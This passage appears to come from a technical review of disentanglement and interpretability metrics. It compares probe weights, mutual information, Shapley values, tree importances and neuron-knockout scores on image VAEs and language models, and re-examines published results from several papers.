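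When two units are copies of each other, shuffling one understates its importance. If each has half of the weight, shuffling one makes them disagree on half of the inputs. The probe performs at chance on those inputs, so its overall accuracy falls only to 75%, compared with 50% if there were no copy. Shuffling also creates inputs that never normally occur, with one copy indicating blue and the other yellow, and the result depends on how the probe classifies them.

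Shapley values avoid relying on a single probe by averaging what a unit adds to performance over every order of adding the units. Let performance be the fraction of the feature's variance that the best linear probe explains. Suppose unit 1 alone explains 0.20 of the variance, unit 2 alone explains none, and together they explain all of it. Unit 1 adds 0.20 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its importance is 0.60. Unit 2 adds 0 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, so its importance is 0.40, and the suppressor again gets a large share. Eastwood and colleagues use SAGE, a method based on Shapley values, to calculate D and C for neural-network probes, which have no natural weights. They warn that a measure based on average performance can be zero for a unit that the probe uses, if the unit helps on some inputs and hurts on others.

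Random forests have their own measure of importance. Each split in a tree divides the inputs by the value of one unit, and a unit's importance is the total amount by which its splits reduce the mixture of classes in the resulting groups. Because this total comes from the training inputs, noise units get some credit for splits that worked by chance. Units with many distinct values get more of this chance credit because they offer more places to split, a bias that Romano and colleagues corrected in their forests. Duplicate units divide the credit, since a tree that has split on one gains nothing by making the same split on another.

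### Features that depend on two units jointly

In the exclusive-or network, where the colour depends on whether the two units are equal, each unit alone has an accuracy of 50% and an MI of zero. Its covariance with colour is also zero, so a least-squares probe gives both units a weight of zero, and Haufe's transformation leaves the zeros unchanged. A straight line that cuts off one corner of the square would classify 75% of the images correctly, but training doesn't produce this line, because both squared error and log-loss are lowest when the weights are zero.

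The two units together carry 1 bit about colour, so we could detect the relationship by calculating MI for pairs of units. Ten units have 45 pairs, but an SAE with 65,000 units has about two billion, and a feature might depend on three units at once. A non-linear probe on all the units is more practical.

Importances from such a probe can credit the right units. Shapley values give each of the two units half the credit, because each adds nothing if it comes first and everything if it comes second. A single decision tree gives all the credit to the unit it uses second, because the first split brings no gain. A forest divides the credit more evenly by using the units in different orders, provided that its trees make the first split even though it brings no immediate gain.

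Joshi and colleagues found a similar advantage when features were spread over several units, such as an angle encoded by its sine and cosine. Disentanglement, calculated from a non-linear probe, stayed close to 1. The mean correlation coefficient, which matches each feature with one unit, fell from about 0.85 with two units per feature to about 0.65 with ten, even though the units still determined every feature.

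Mahon and colleagues argue that relationships like exclusive-or occur in trained image models, because a small neural network predicts the features much better than a linear probe does. For β-VAE on dSprites, the network's average accuracy is 89.4% and the linear probe's is 46.2%. This shows that the encoding is non-linear but not that it involves several units, because a linear probe also does badly when a class corresponds to a middle range of a single unit's values.

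### Neuron knockout

Neuron knockout is better evidence of where the information is. Mahon and colleagues first assign a different unit to each feature, as in SNC. They then train one neural network to predict the feature from all the units and another to predict it from all the units except the assigned one. The score is the difference in accuracy,

$$\text{NK} = a_{\text{all}} - a_{\text{without}} .$$

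Because the second network trains without the unit, it can learn to use any other source of the same information, including a combination of several units. A small difference means that the probe doesn't need the assigned unit. These are the results for two image collections, in percentage points of raw accuracy averaged over features:

| Model | dSprites, all units | dSprites, NK | 3dshapes, all units | 3dshapes, NK |
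|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 89.4 | 39.9 | 99.8 | 8.0 |
| β-TCVAE | 86.2 | 31.3 | 99.9 | 8.1 |
| FactorVAE | 77.1 | 32.9 | 98.1 | 16.8 |
| PartedVAE, no labels | 70.7 | 34.9 | 96.2 | 60.2 |
| PartedVAE, some labels | 48.5 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 41.8 |
| WeakDE | 79.0 | 5.9 | 99.8 | 2.5 |

Mahon and colleagues' main table gives 99.8 for WeakDE on dSprites. This is probably a mistake, since a later table gives 79.0 for the same quantity and the two tables agree for all the other models.

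On 3dshapes, a neural network can still predict a feature from β-VAE's units with about 92% accuracy after the unit assigned to that feature is removed, so the other units contain nearly all the same information. For PartedVAE without labels, accuracy drops by 60 points, which makes it much closer to the ideal of one unit per feature. Mahon and colleagues note that a low score isn't necessarily a fault, because a network that can lose any unit without losing information is more robust.

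Knockout scores need adjusting for chance when features differ in their number of classes, because a probe can lose at most 50 percentage points of accuracy on a feature with two balanced classes but up to 97.5 on one with forty. The chance level $r$ cancels out of the numerator, so the adjusted score is $\text{NK}/(1 - r)$.

A high knockout score shows that the probe depends on the unit, but the unit alone may not be enough to decode the feature. The next table shows the effect of knocking out each unit in turn in the three small networks discussed above. Each cell gives the values for unit 1 and unit 2. The weight shares for the copies assume a ridge penalty.

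| Network | Accuracy alone | Share of linear weight | Haufe's transformation | Loss from knockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour plus disturbance; disturbance | 0.69, 0.50 | 53%, 47% | 1, 0 | 0.50, 0.31 |
| Two copies of colour | 1, 1 | 50%, 50% | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.50, 0.50 | none | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50 |

Removing either unit of the exclusive-or network lowers accuracy by 0.50, the same drop as removing a single unit that encodes colour perfectly. The accuracy of each unit on its own distinguishes these cases, since it is 0.50 for the exclusive-or units and 1 for the perfect unit. Ranking units by knockout also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a new neural network for every pair of unit and feature.

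### Ranking the units of language models

Dalvi and colleagues used probe weights to find which units encode grammatical properties in two LSTM models, a translation model and a model that predicts the next word. They trained elastic-net probes on 20,000 sentences to predict properties such as each word's part of speech, and ranked the units by absolute weight.

To test the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom 10% of the units. In one version they set the other units to zero and used the original probe (masking). In the other they trained a new probe on the remaining units. These are the accuracies for parts of speech, in percent:

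| Model and language | All units | Top 10%, masked | Bottom 10%, masked | Top 10%, retrained | Bottom 10%, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, English | 93.5 | 69.8 | 15.8 | 89.1 | 80.6 |
| Translation, French | 93.2 | 63.2 | 23.8 | 88.4 | 72.1 |
| Next word, English | 92.9 | 54.2 | 18.4 | 85.8 | 62.4 |
| Next word, German | 92.3 | 39.7 | 16.7 | 87.2 | 41.7 |

Masking is a weak test of the ranking, because a probe that gives some units tiny weights is bound to do badly when it has only those units. The retrained probes show that the ranking is informative, since the top units give higher accuracy than the bottom units in every row. But a low weight doesn't mean a unit carries little information. In the English translation model, a probe retrained on only the lowest-ranked tenth of the units still reaches 80.6% accuracy.

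Giving each English word its most frequent tag is a baseline that is right 91.6% of the time. With this baseline as the chance level, the probe on all units of the translation model has an adjusted accuracy of only 0.23, and the probes on the top 10% score below the baseline. Much of the information in the top-ranked units may therefore be about which word is present, rather than about its role in the sentence.

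Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many of the top units made up 25% of the total weight for each class. Months of the year needed only a couple of units, while nouns and verbs needed several dozen. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied elastic-net probes to pretrained transformers and similarly found that interjections were concentrated in fewer units than verbs. These counts depend on the penalty as well as on the model, because a stronger ridge penalty spreads the weight over more of the correlated units.

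### Good probes and good rankings

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object to testing a ranking with the probe that produced it. High accuracy may then be due to a good probe with a poor ranking. They separated the two by combining every ranking with every probe, using 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in M-BERT, a multilingual model with 768 units per layer. They compared three ways of ranking units:

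- Linear ranks units by their absolute weights in an elastic-net probe, averaged over classes.
- Gaussian uses a probe that treats the units' values within each class as normally distributed. It adds units one at a time, always choosing the one that improves the probe most.
- Probeless ranks units by the differences between their average values in each class, with no probe at all.

In almost half of the combinations, as expected, every ranking beat a random order, and a random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the ranking. In some of these, the Gaussian probe was more accurate with random or even reversed rankings than the linear probe was with its own best units. In others, the Gaussian probe failed and the linear probe had the same advantage over it.

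With few units, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than its own, and its own ranking became better only as the number of units grew. We would expect this if weights measure what a unit adds to all the others, because a unit that is valuable in a probe with 768 units may be of little use in a probe with ten. The Gaussian probe's high accuracy was partly due to memorisation, since it had lower selectivity on control tasks than the linear probe.

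Antverg and Belinkov then tested whether the model uses the highest-ranked units. They shifted the units' values from the average for one class towards the average for another, such as from present to past tense. They counted a success when the model produced the right word in the wrong form, such as "made" instead of "makes", and increased the number of shifted units until successes levelled off. The next table averages their published figures over eight attributes and three layers. These averages do not appear in the paper.

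| Model | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-BERT | 21% with 93 units | 16% with 91 units | 25% with 59 units |
| XLM-R (multilingual) | 20% with 79 units | 9% with 90 units | 20% with 51 units |
| Three single-language models | 36% with 51 units | 32% with 53 units | 36% with 33 units |

The Gaussian ranking, which did best with small sets of units in the probing tests, did worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a probe can find and the information the model uses overlap but aren't the same. They also conclude that Probeless is the best ranking for finding units that the model uses, though it averages more successes than Linear only in M-BERT.

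Probeless's more consistent advantage is that it needs fewer units, but the experiment favours it here. The experiment shifts each selected unit's activation in proportion to the difference between the unit's class averages, and Probeless selects the units with the largest differences, so it usually changes the model's activations more for the same number of units. A fairer comparison would change the activations by the same total amount for each ranking.

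Setting units to zero was much less informative than shifting them. In most cases, the researchers could remove about 400 of the 768 units in layer 2 without affecting the output. For Spanish gender in that layer, shifting the top 50 Probeless units succeeded 37% of the time, while setting the same units to zero never succeeded.

Jiang gives a reason why removing what a probe uses may have little effect. If a model stores a feature in two identical units and all of the probe's weight is on one, deleting that unit leaves the feature intact in the other. Jiang deleted the direction given by a probe's weights from the activations of small sequence models and then trained a new probe. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

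Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. In a pretrained Mamba model that tracked parity, deleting a single direction had reduced accuracy on the task by only 0.02%, but deleting the whole set removed almost all of the accuracy. Deleting the same number of random directions had little effect, so the model did depend on the information, though it hardly depended on the direction the first probe's weights had picked out.

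## Experiments that compare the measures

To find out which measure works best, researchers need a correct answer to check the scores against. They can use performance on a task that a good representation should make easier, or build a representation by hand with a known structure. They can also remove the units that a measure selects and see how much information is lost. Some researchers only check whether the measures agree with each other, which is weaker evidence because measures can be wrong in the same way.

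### Recognising new combinations

Mahon and colleagues tested image models on combinations of features missing from the training images. A network that encodes shape and size in separate units should help a probe recognise a small square even if the training images included only large squares and small circles. They picked one shape and one size, removed every image with that combination, and trained an image model on the rest. They then trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the features from the model's units, again without the missing combination, and tested it on the missing images. A prediction counted as correct only if shape and size were both right. They repeated this for five combinations on dSprites, eight on 3dshapes and six on MPI3D, a collection of images of objects on a robot arm.

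After adjustment for chance, none of the six models scored above 2.4% on dSprites or MPI3D, and their scores on 3dshapes ranged from 6% to 30%. Even MTD, which was trained with feature labels, scored zero on all three datasets, although its accuracy on ordinary test images was at least 95%.

Mahon and colleagues then correlated the task scores with each measure, over the 18 pairs of model and collection and over the six models on 3dshapes alone:

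| Measure | Based on | All 18 pairs | 3dshapes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNC | Adjusted single-unit accuracy | 0.850 | 0.849 |
| Neuron knockout | Accuracy lost without a unit | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| MIG | Mutual information | 0.571 | 0.800 |
| MED | Mutual information | 0.566 | 0.785 |
| DCI, combined | Boosted decision trees | 0.493 | 0.717 |
| D alone | Boosted decision trees | 0.457 | 0.472 |
| C alone | Boosted decision trees | 0.414 | 0.819 |
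| SAP | Single-unit predictions | 0.311 | 0.726 |

SNC has the highest correlation in both columns, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the table. Twelve of the 18 task scores are zero or close to it, so the correlations in the first column depend heavily on whether a measure gives higher scores on 3dshapes than on the other two collections. Each correlation in the second column is based on only six data points. By the usual approximation, SNC's correlation of 0.849 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.98, which includes every other value in that column. The main text gives p < 0.01 for both of SNC's correlations, but the calculation in the appendix gives about 0.03 for 3dshapes.

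PartedVAE with some labels has a large influence on the correlations. It has both the highest SNC and the highest task score on 3dshapes. When we recalculate from the published scores without it, SNC's correlation on 3dshapes falls to 0.44, below those of MIG (0.66) and MED (0.62). Over the remaining 17 pairs, SNC's correlation is still higher than MIG's (0.69 against 0.32).

That model's task score is also suspicious. The published table gives it 0% for shape, 30.3% for size and 30.3% for both together. If the chance level is uniform guessing among the four shapes and eight sizes, a score of 0% for shape means a raw accuracy of at most 25%. A probe can't get both features right more often than it gets shape right, so the score for both can be at most (0.25 − 1/32)/(1 − 1/32), or about 23%. Either the entry is wrong or the scores were calculated with a different chance level.

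SNC also resembles the task more closely than the other measures do. SNC and the task score are both accuracies adjusted for chance, with negative values replaced by zero. Mahon and colleagues calculated SNC as the product of the scores for shape and size, the two features in the task, but averaged most of the other measures over all features. They also tried the product for some of the others, which raised SAP's correlation over the 18 pairs from 0.311 to 0.626 but lowered that of informativeness from 0.535 to −0.052. How the features are combined can therefore matter as much as the choice of measure.

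Nobody compared SNC with a version that uses raw accuracy, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from the adjustment for chance. The adjustment could well help over all 18 pairs. Guessing gets shape and size both right on 1 in 18 dSprites images but only 1 in 32 on 3dshapes, so raw accuracy would raise the scores more on dSprites, where the task scores are almost zero. For β-VAE on dSprites, the product is 7% with the adjustment and about 20% without it. But SNC, unlike the other measures, assigns a different unit to each feature, which could also explain its lead.

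A low task score can come from the probe rather than the representation. If small squares are missing from the training data, small size becomes evidence against "square", and a probe can learn this even when shape and size have separate units. Mahon and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter because, they argue, a linear probe couldn't learn such a relationship, yet it did even worse. However, a linear probe can learn it by giving the size unit a negative weight for "square". The task therefore tests how the probe handles unfamiliar inputs as well as what the units encode.

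### Replacing tree importances with mutual information

Cao and colleagues proposed MED, the version of D based on mutual information, for networks with about a thousand units. The networks in the combination experiment are much smaller, so the experiment doesn't test MED at that size. It does show the effect of changing the entries of the importance matrix while keeping the formula almost the same (MED also rescales the columns). On 3dshapes, the correlation with the task rises from 0.47 for D to 0.79 for MED.

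For these models, choosing between mutual information and tree importances mattered more than choosing between a gap and an entropy. Over the 18 pairs, the published scores for MIG, which uses a gap, and MED, which uses an entropy, have a correlation of 0.996. The correlation between MED and D is about 0.90. Both use the same formula, but MED applies it to mutual information and D applies it to tree importances.

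Neither set of entries consists of linear-probe weights, so we can't learn from this experiment how well those weights would have performed. We need the experiments with constructed representations for that.

### Noise

Carbonneau and colleagues built a representation with eight features and eight units, each unit a copy of one feature. They gradually replaced the units' values with random numbers, using 20,000 inputs and averaging over 100 repetitions. Since the structure was known, a good measure should give a perfect score at the start and a score close to zero at the end.

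Lasso weights failed at the end, when the units were pure noise, giving values above 0.3 for both D and C. As with the null encoder, the few accidental weights that survived the penalty made units look specialised. With importances from a random forest, D and C were close to zero. Mutual information gave scores near zero in most formulas, but the modularity score was still too high. This score compares each unit's mutual information about other features with its own highest value, and for a noise unit all of these values are tiny and similar.

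With moderate noise, the order was reversed. Scores based on mutual information fell quickly because the noise moved values into neighbouring bins, while D and C stayed high. Which behaviour is better depends on what the score is for. Noise makes the units encode the features less well but leaves each feature in its own unit, so D and C should stay high. MIG should fall because it is also meant to reflect the amount of information.

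Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024), in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations*, repeated the experiment with six features and got partly different results. D and C fell slowly at first, then sharply when noise made up about 80% of each unit's value. The modularity score did fall to zero. These differences suggest that implementation details matter a great deal, even in a simple simulation.

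### Curved relationships

In another test, Carbonneau and colleagues kept each feature in its own unit but made the relationship between the feature and the unit's value increasingly curved. The value always rose with the feature, so no information was lost and every score should have stayed perfect, but scores based on binned mutual information fell.

The size of the error can be calculated from their formula. At the most extreme setting, the unit's value is close to 0.5 for most inputs and changes rapidly only at the ends of the feature's range. With ten bins of equal width, about 97% of the inputs fall into the two middle bins. The estimated mutual information is about 1.07 bits out of 3.32, so MIG would be about 0.32 for a perfect representation. Ten bins with equal numbers of inputs would give the correct score of 1, because they depend only on the order of the values, so the error comes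 from the equal-width bins rather than from mutual information itself. Julka and colleagues also tried MIG with an estimator that uses distances between neighbouring points instead of bins. This version was more stable than the binned one, but its score also declined at the more extreme settings.

The two papers disagree about whether Lasso weights stay reliable when the relationship between features and units is curved. Carbonneau and colleagues found that D and C stayed accurate because the relationship always rises, although the probe's predictions got worse. Julka and colleagues used the same curve and found that D and C declined and became more variable. When the features are independent, the ideal linear probe gives the wrong units a weight of zero however curved the relationship is, so the decline is more likely to come from estimation error or the strength of the penalty than from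 the curve itself.

### Copies and mixtures

Lasso weights can also fail to show that several units encode the same feature. Carbonneau and colleagues gave each feature two identical units, and then four, which should lower completeness in both cases. With eight units in total, the formula gives 0.67 for two equally important copies and 0.33 for four. The random forest gave similar values, 0.7 and 0.4. Lasso gave 1.0 both times because the fitted probe used only one copy. MIG was zero both times. It uses only the two best units for each feature, so it can't distinguish two copies from four.

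The same limitation appears when units mix features. When each unit was an equal mixture of two features, MIG fell to zero, as it would have if each unit had mixed all eight. D distinguishes these cases, because a unit that is equally important for two of eight features has $D_i = 1 - \log_8 2 \approx 0.67$. Based on all their tests, Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best general choice. But it takes by far the most computation of the measures they tested, and the forest's settings need careful tuning.

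### The exclusivity index

Julka and colleagues designed their own measure, the exclusivity disentanglement index (EDI), to avoid both bins and probe weights. They estimate mutual information with a small neural network and divide each unit's information about a feature by the information that all the units carry about it together:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{I(U_i; Y_j)}{I(U_1, \dots, U_m; Y_j)} .$$

For a list of $n$ such values with largest value $a_{\max}$, the exclusivity is

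$$a_{\max} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{n - 1} \sum_{\text{others}} a_i^2} .$$

Applied to the features for one unit, this is the EDI version of D, and applied to the units for one feature, it is the version of C. To test it, they built representations that were either good or bad in each of three respects. These are their results for a perfect representation and for three with a single fault:

| Measure | No fault | Little information | Feature split between units | Unit shared by features |
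|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIG | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| D (DCI) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| C (DCI) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| D (EDI) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| C (EDI) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

MIG drops for all three faults, so we can't identify which one is present from a low MIG value, but we can from DCI and EDI scores. Julka and colleagues consider EDI better calibrated because it gives lower scores than DCI for the faults it should detect (0.43 against 0.57, and 0.57 against 0.68). However, the construction doesn't determine how low the right score is, and the two measures have the same pattern.

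Like C, EDI rises when a network has more dead units. If two units are copies and the others are dead, both copies have $R = 1$. The exclusivity is then $1 - \sqrt{1/(m - 1)}$, which is 0 with two units, 0.67 with ten and 0.97 with a thousand.

### Correlated features

In all these constructions the features were independent. Real features often aren't, and then the three ways of filling the importance matrix give different answers even for a perfect network. Suppose unit 1 is exactly shape and unit 2 is exactly size, with two balanced classes each, and that the two features agree on 90% of the images. The importances for shape are:

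| Measure | Unit 1 (shape) | Unit 2 (size) | Unit 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-adjusted accuracy | 1 | 0.80 | 56% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 0.53 | 65% |
| Linear-probe weight | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Accuracy and mutual information correctly show that the size unit carries information about shape. But the network is no worse than one trained on independent features, and only the probe weights reflect this. Adjusting accuracy for chance doesn't make it reflect this too, because unit 2's 90% accuracy isn't due to chance.

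Joshi and colleagues measured this effect with perfect encoders of normally distributed features. With five or more features, MIG was about 0.8 rather than 1 even when the features were independent, and it fell to about 0.2 as the correlation between them rose to 0.99. D from a probe on all the units was more stable and distinguished perfect encoders from ones that mixed the features. But it fell almost to zero for even moderately mixed encoders, so it could barely distinguish them from an encoder that carried no information.

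Correlation can also make a bad encoder look good. The mean correlation coefficient, which matches each feature with a different unit, is the clearest case. Suppose unit 1 is feature 1 plus $\varepsilon$ times feature 2, and unit 2 is the reverse, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the features have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of $\rho$, each unit's correlation with its own feature is

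$$\frac{1 + \varepsilon\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\rho}} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the score is 0.89 for independent features and an almost perfect 0.99 for $\rho = 0.9$, even though the units are mixed to the same degree in both cases.

### Missing features and surplus units

An encoder may also leave out some features. Joshi and colleagues started with ten features and removed units one at a time, while the remaining units still encoded their features perfectly. Scores based on mutual information fell, as they should, because a feature that no unit encodes adds nothing to the average. The mean correlation coefficient stayed at 1 even when only one unit was left, because it averages only over matched pairs.

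Their paper is inconsistent about D. In a proof and one figure, D stays perfect with nine of the ten features missing, but in another figure it declines steadily. The probe could explain the difference, because the paper describes it as Lasso in some places and boosted trees in others. Lasso gives a missing feature weights near zero, so the feature has almost no influence on D. Tree software usually scales each feature's importances to add up to 1, so a missing feature still gets a full column of meaningless importances. With one unit left, that unit would appear equally important for all ten features and D would be 0.

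SAEs normally have more units than features. Joshi and colleagues made every unit a mixture of all five features and increased the number of units. D should have stayed low, but it rose from about 0.42 with one and a half times as many units as features to about 0.80 with ten times as many. This is likely because a large set of random mixtures contains some that are nearly pure. With five random mixtures of five features, the one closest to a given feature typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to it, and with fifty, about 0.9. A probe that tends to use a few good units will concentrate its importance on these nearly pure ones, which raises D.

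Spreading each feature over its own group of units left D close to 1 but lowered the scores based on mutual information. These scores fell further as the groups grew, because each unit carried less of the information about its feature.

In Mueller and colleagues' matrix of a language model's SAE units against four features, the units outnumbered the features by far more than ten to one. If D behaves as it did in the simulation, a high value for such a matrix may partly reflect the size of the SAE. Computing D for the same number of random mixtures of the activations would show how much of the value comes from size.

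### Removing the most important units

Constructed representations may differ from those of trained networks in important ways. A removal test works on a trained network even if no one knows its structure. If a measure identifies the one unit that encodes a feature, deleting that unit should make the feature hard to predict.

In *An extension of disentanglement metrics and its application to voice* (2023), Zhang, Le Blouch and colleagues tried this on artificial vowels with five features: pitch, the rate at which the pitch fades, and three formants (the resonant frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another). They trained a β-TCVAE with eight units and calculated importances with boosted trees. Each formant appeared to have its own unit, with at least 98% of the importance.

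They then removed the most important unit for each feature, trained a new probe on the remaining units, and repeated this until one unit was left. This procedure, which they call latent decimation, extends neuron knockout to several units. The new probes could still predict the formants with reasonable accuracy after the units that supposedly encoded them were gone. Zhang and colleagues report the same result for other models and artificial datasets.

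For the first formant, their figures make it possible to compare the original importances with mutual information, given here as a percentage of the feature's entropy:

| Unit | Tree importance (%) | Normalised MI (%) | Order of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 79 | 1st |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 2nd |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 3rd |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 4th |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 5th |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 6th |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 7th |
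| 4 | 0 | 1 | Last left |

Apart from ties, mutual information ranks the units in the order in which the new probes came to rely on them. The original tree importances, before rounding, rank unit 7 second and unit 2 last. Completeness for this formant is about 0.97 with tree importances and about 0.51 with mutual information.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the choice of probe biases DCI, and they recommend filling the matrix with mutual information. But their test favours mutual information to some extent, because once the best unit is removed, the result depends on how much information each remaining unit carries by itself, which mutual information measures. The trees correctly indicated that a probe with access to unit 0 hardly needs the others. For exclusive-or, where neither unit carries any information alone, the removal test would favour a non-linear probe.

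### Agreement between measures

When the right answer is unknown, researchers often check whether different measures rank networks in the same order. Carbonneau and colleagues trained β-VAE with 36 combinations of settings on two image collections, Cars3D and SmallNORB, and ranked the resulting networks with each measure. The rank correlations were often weak and sometimes negative, even between measures of the same property, so the best settings depended on the measure used. Locatello and colleagues had earlier found that five of six measures agreed on the dSprites images but agreed only mildly on more realistic ones.

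Two experiments on 3dshapes appear to contradict each other. Julka and colleagues ranked 45 β-VAE and FactorVAE networks with different settings and random seeds. MIG had a negative rank correlation with every other measure except the EDI version of C, and DCI did not correlate with most of the measures. But MIG and D have a correlation of 0.97 in the scores Mahon and colleagues published for six models on the same images.

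The range of models may explain this. Two of the six are versions of PartedVAE, and both score far higher than the other four on MIG and D. Among those four, the rank correlation between MIG and D is only 0.2. β-VAE has the highest MIG and FactorVAE has the highest D, although WeakDE is last on both.
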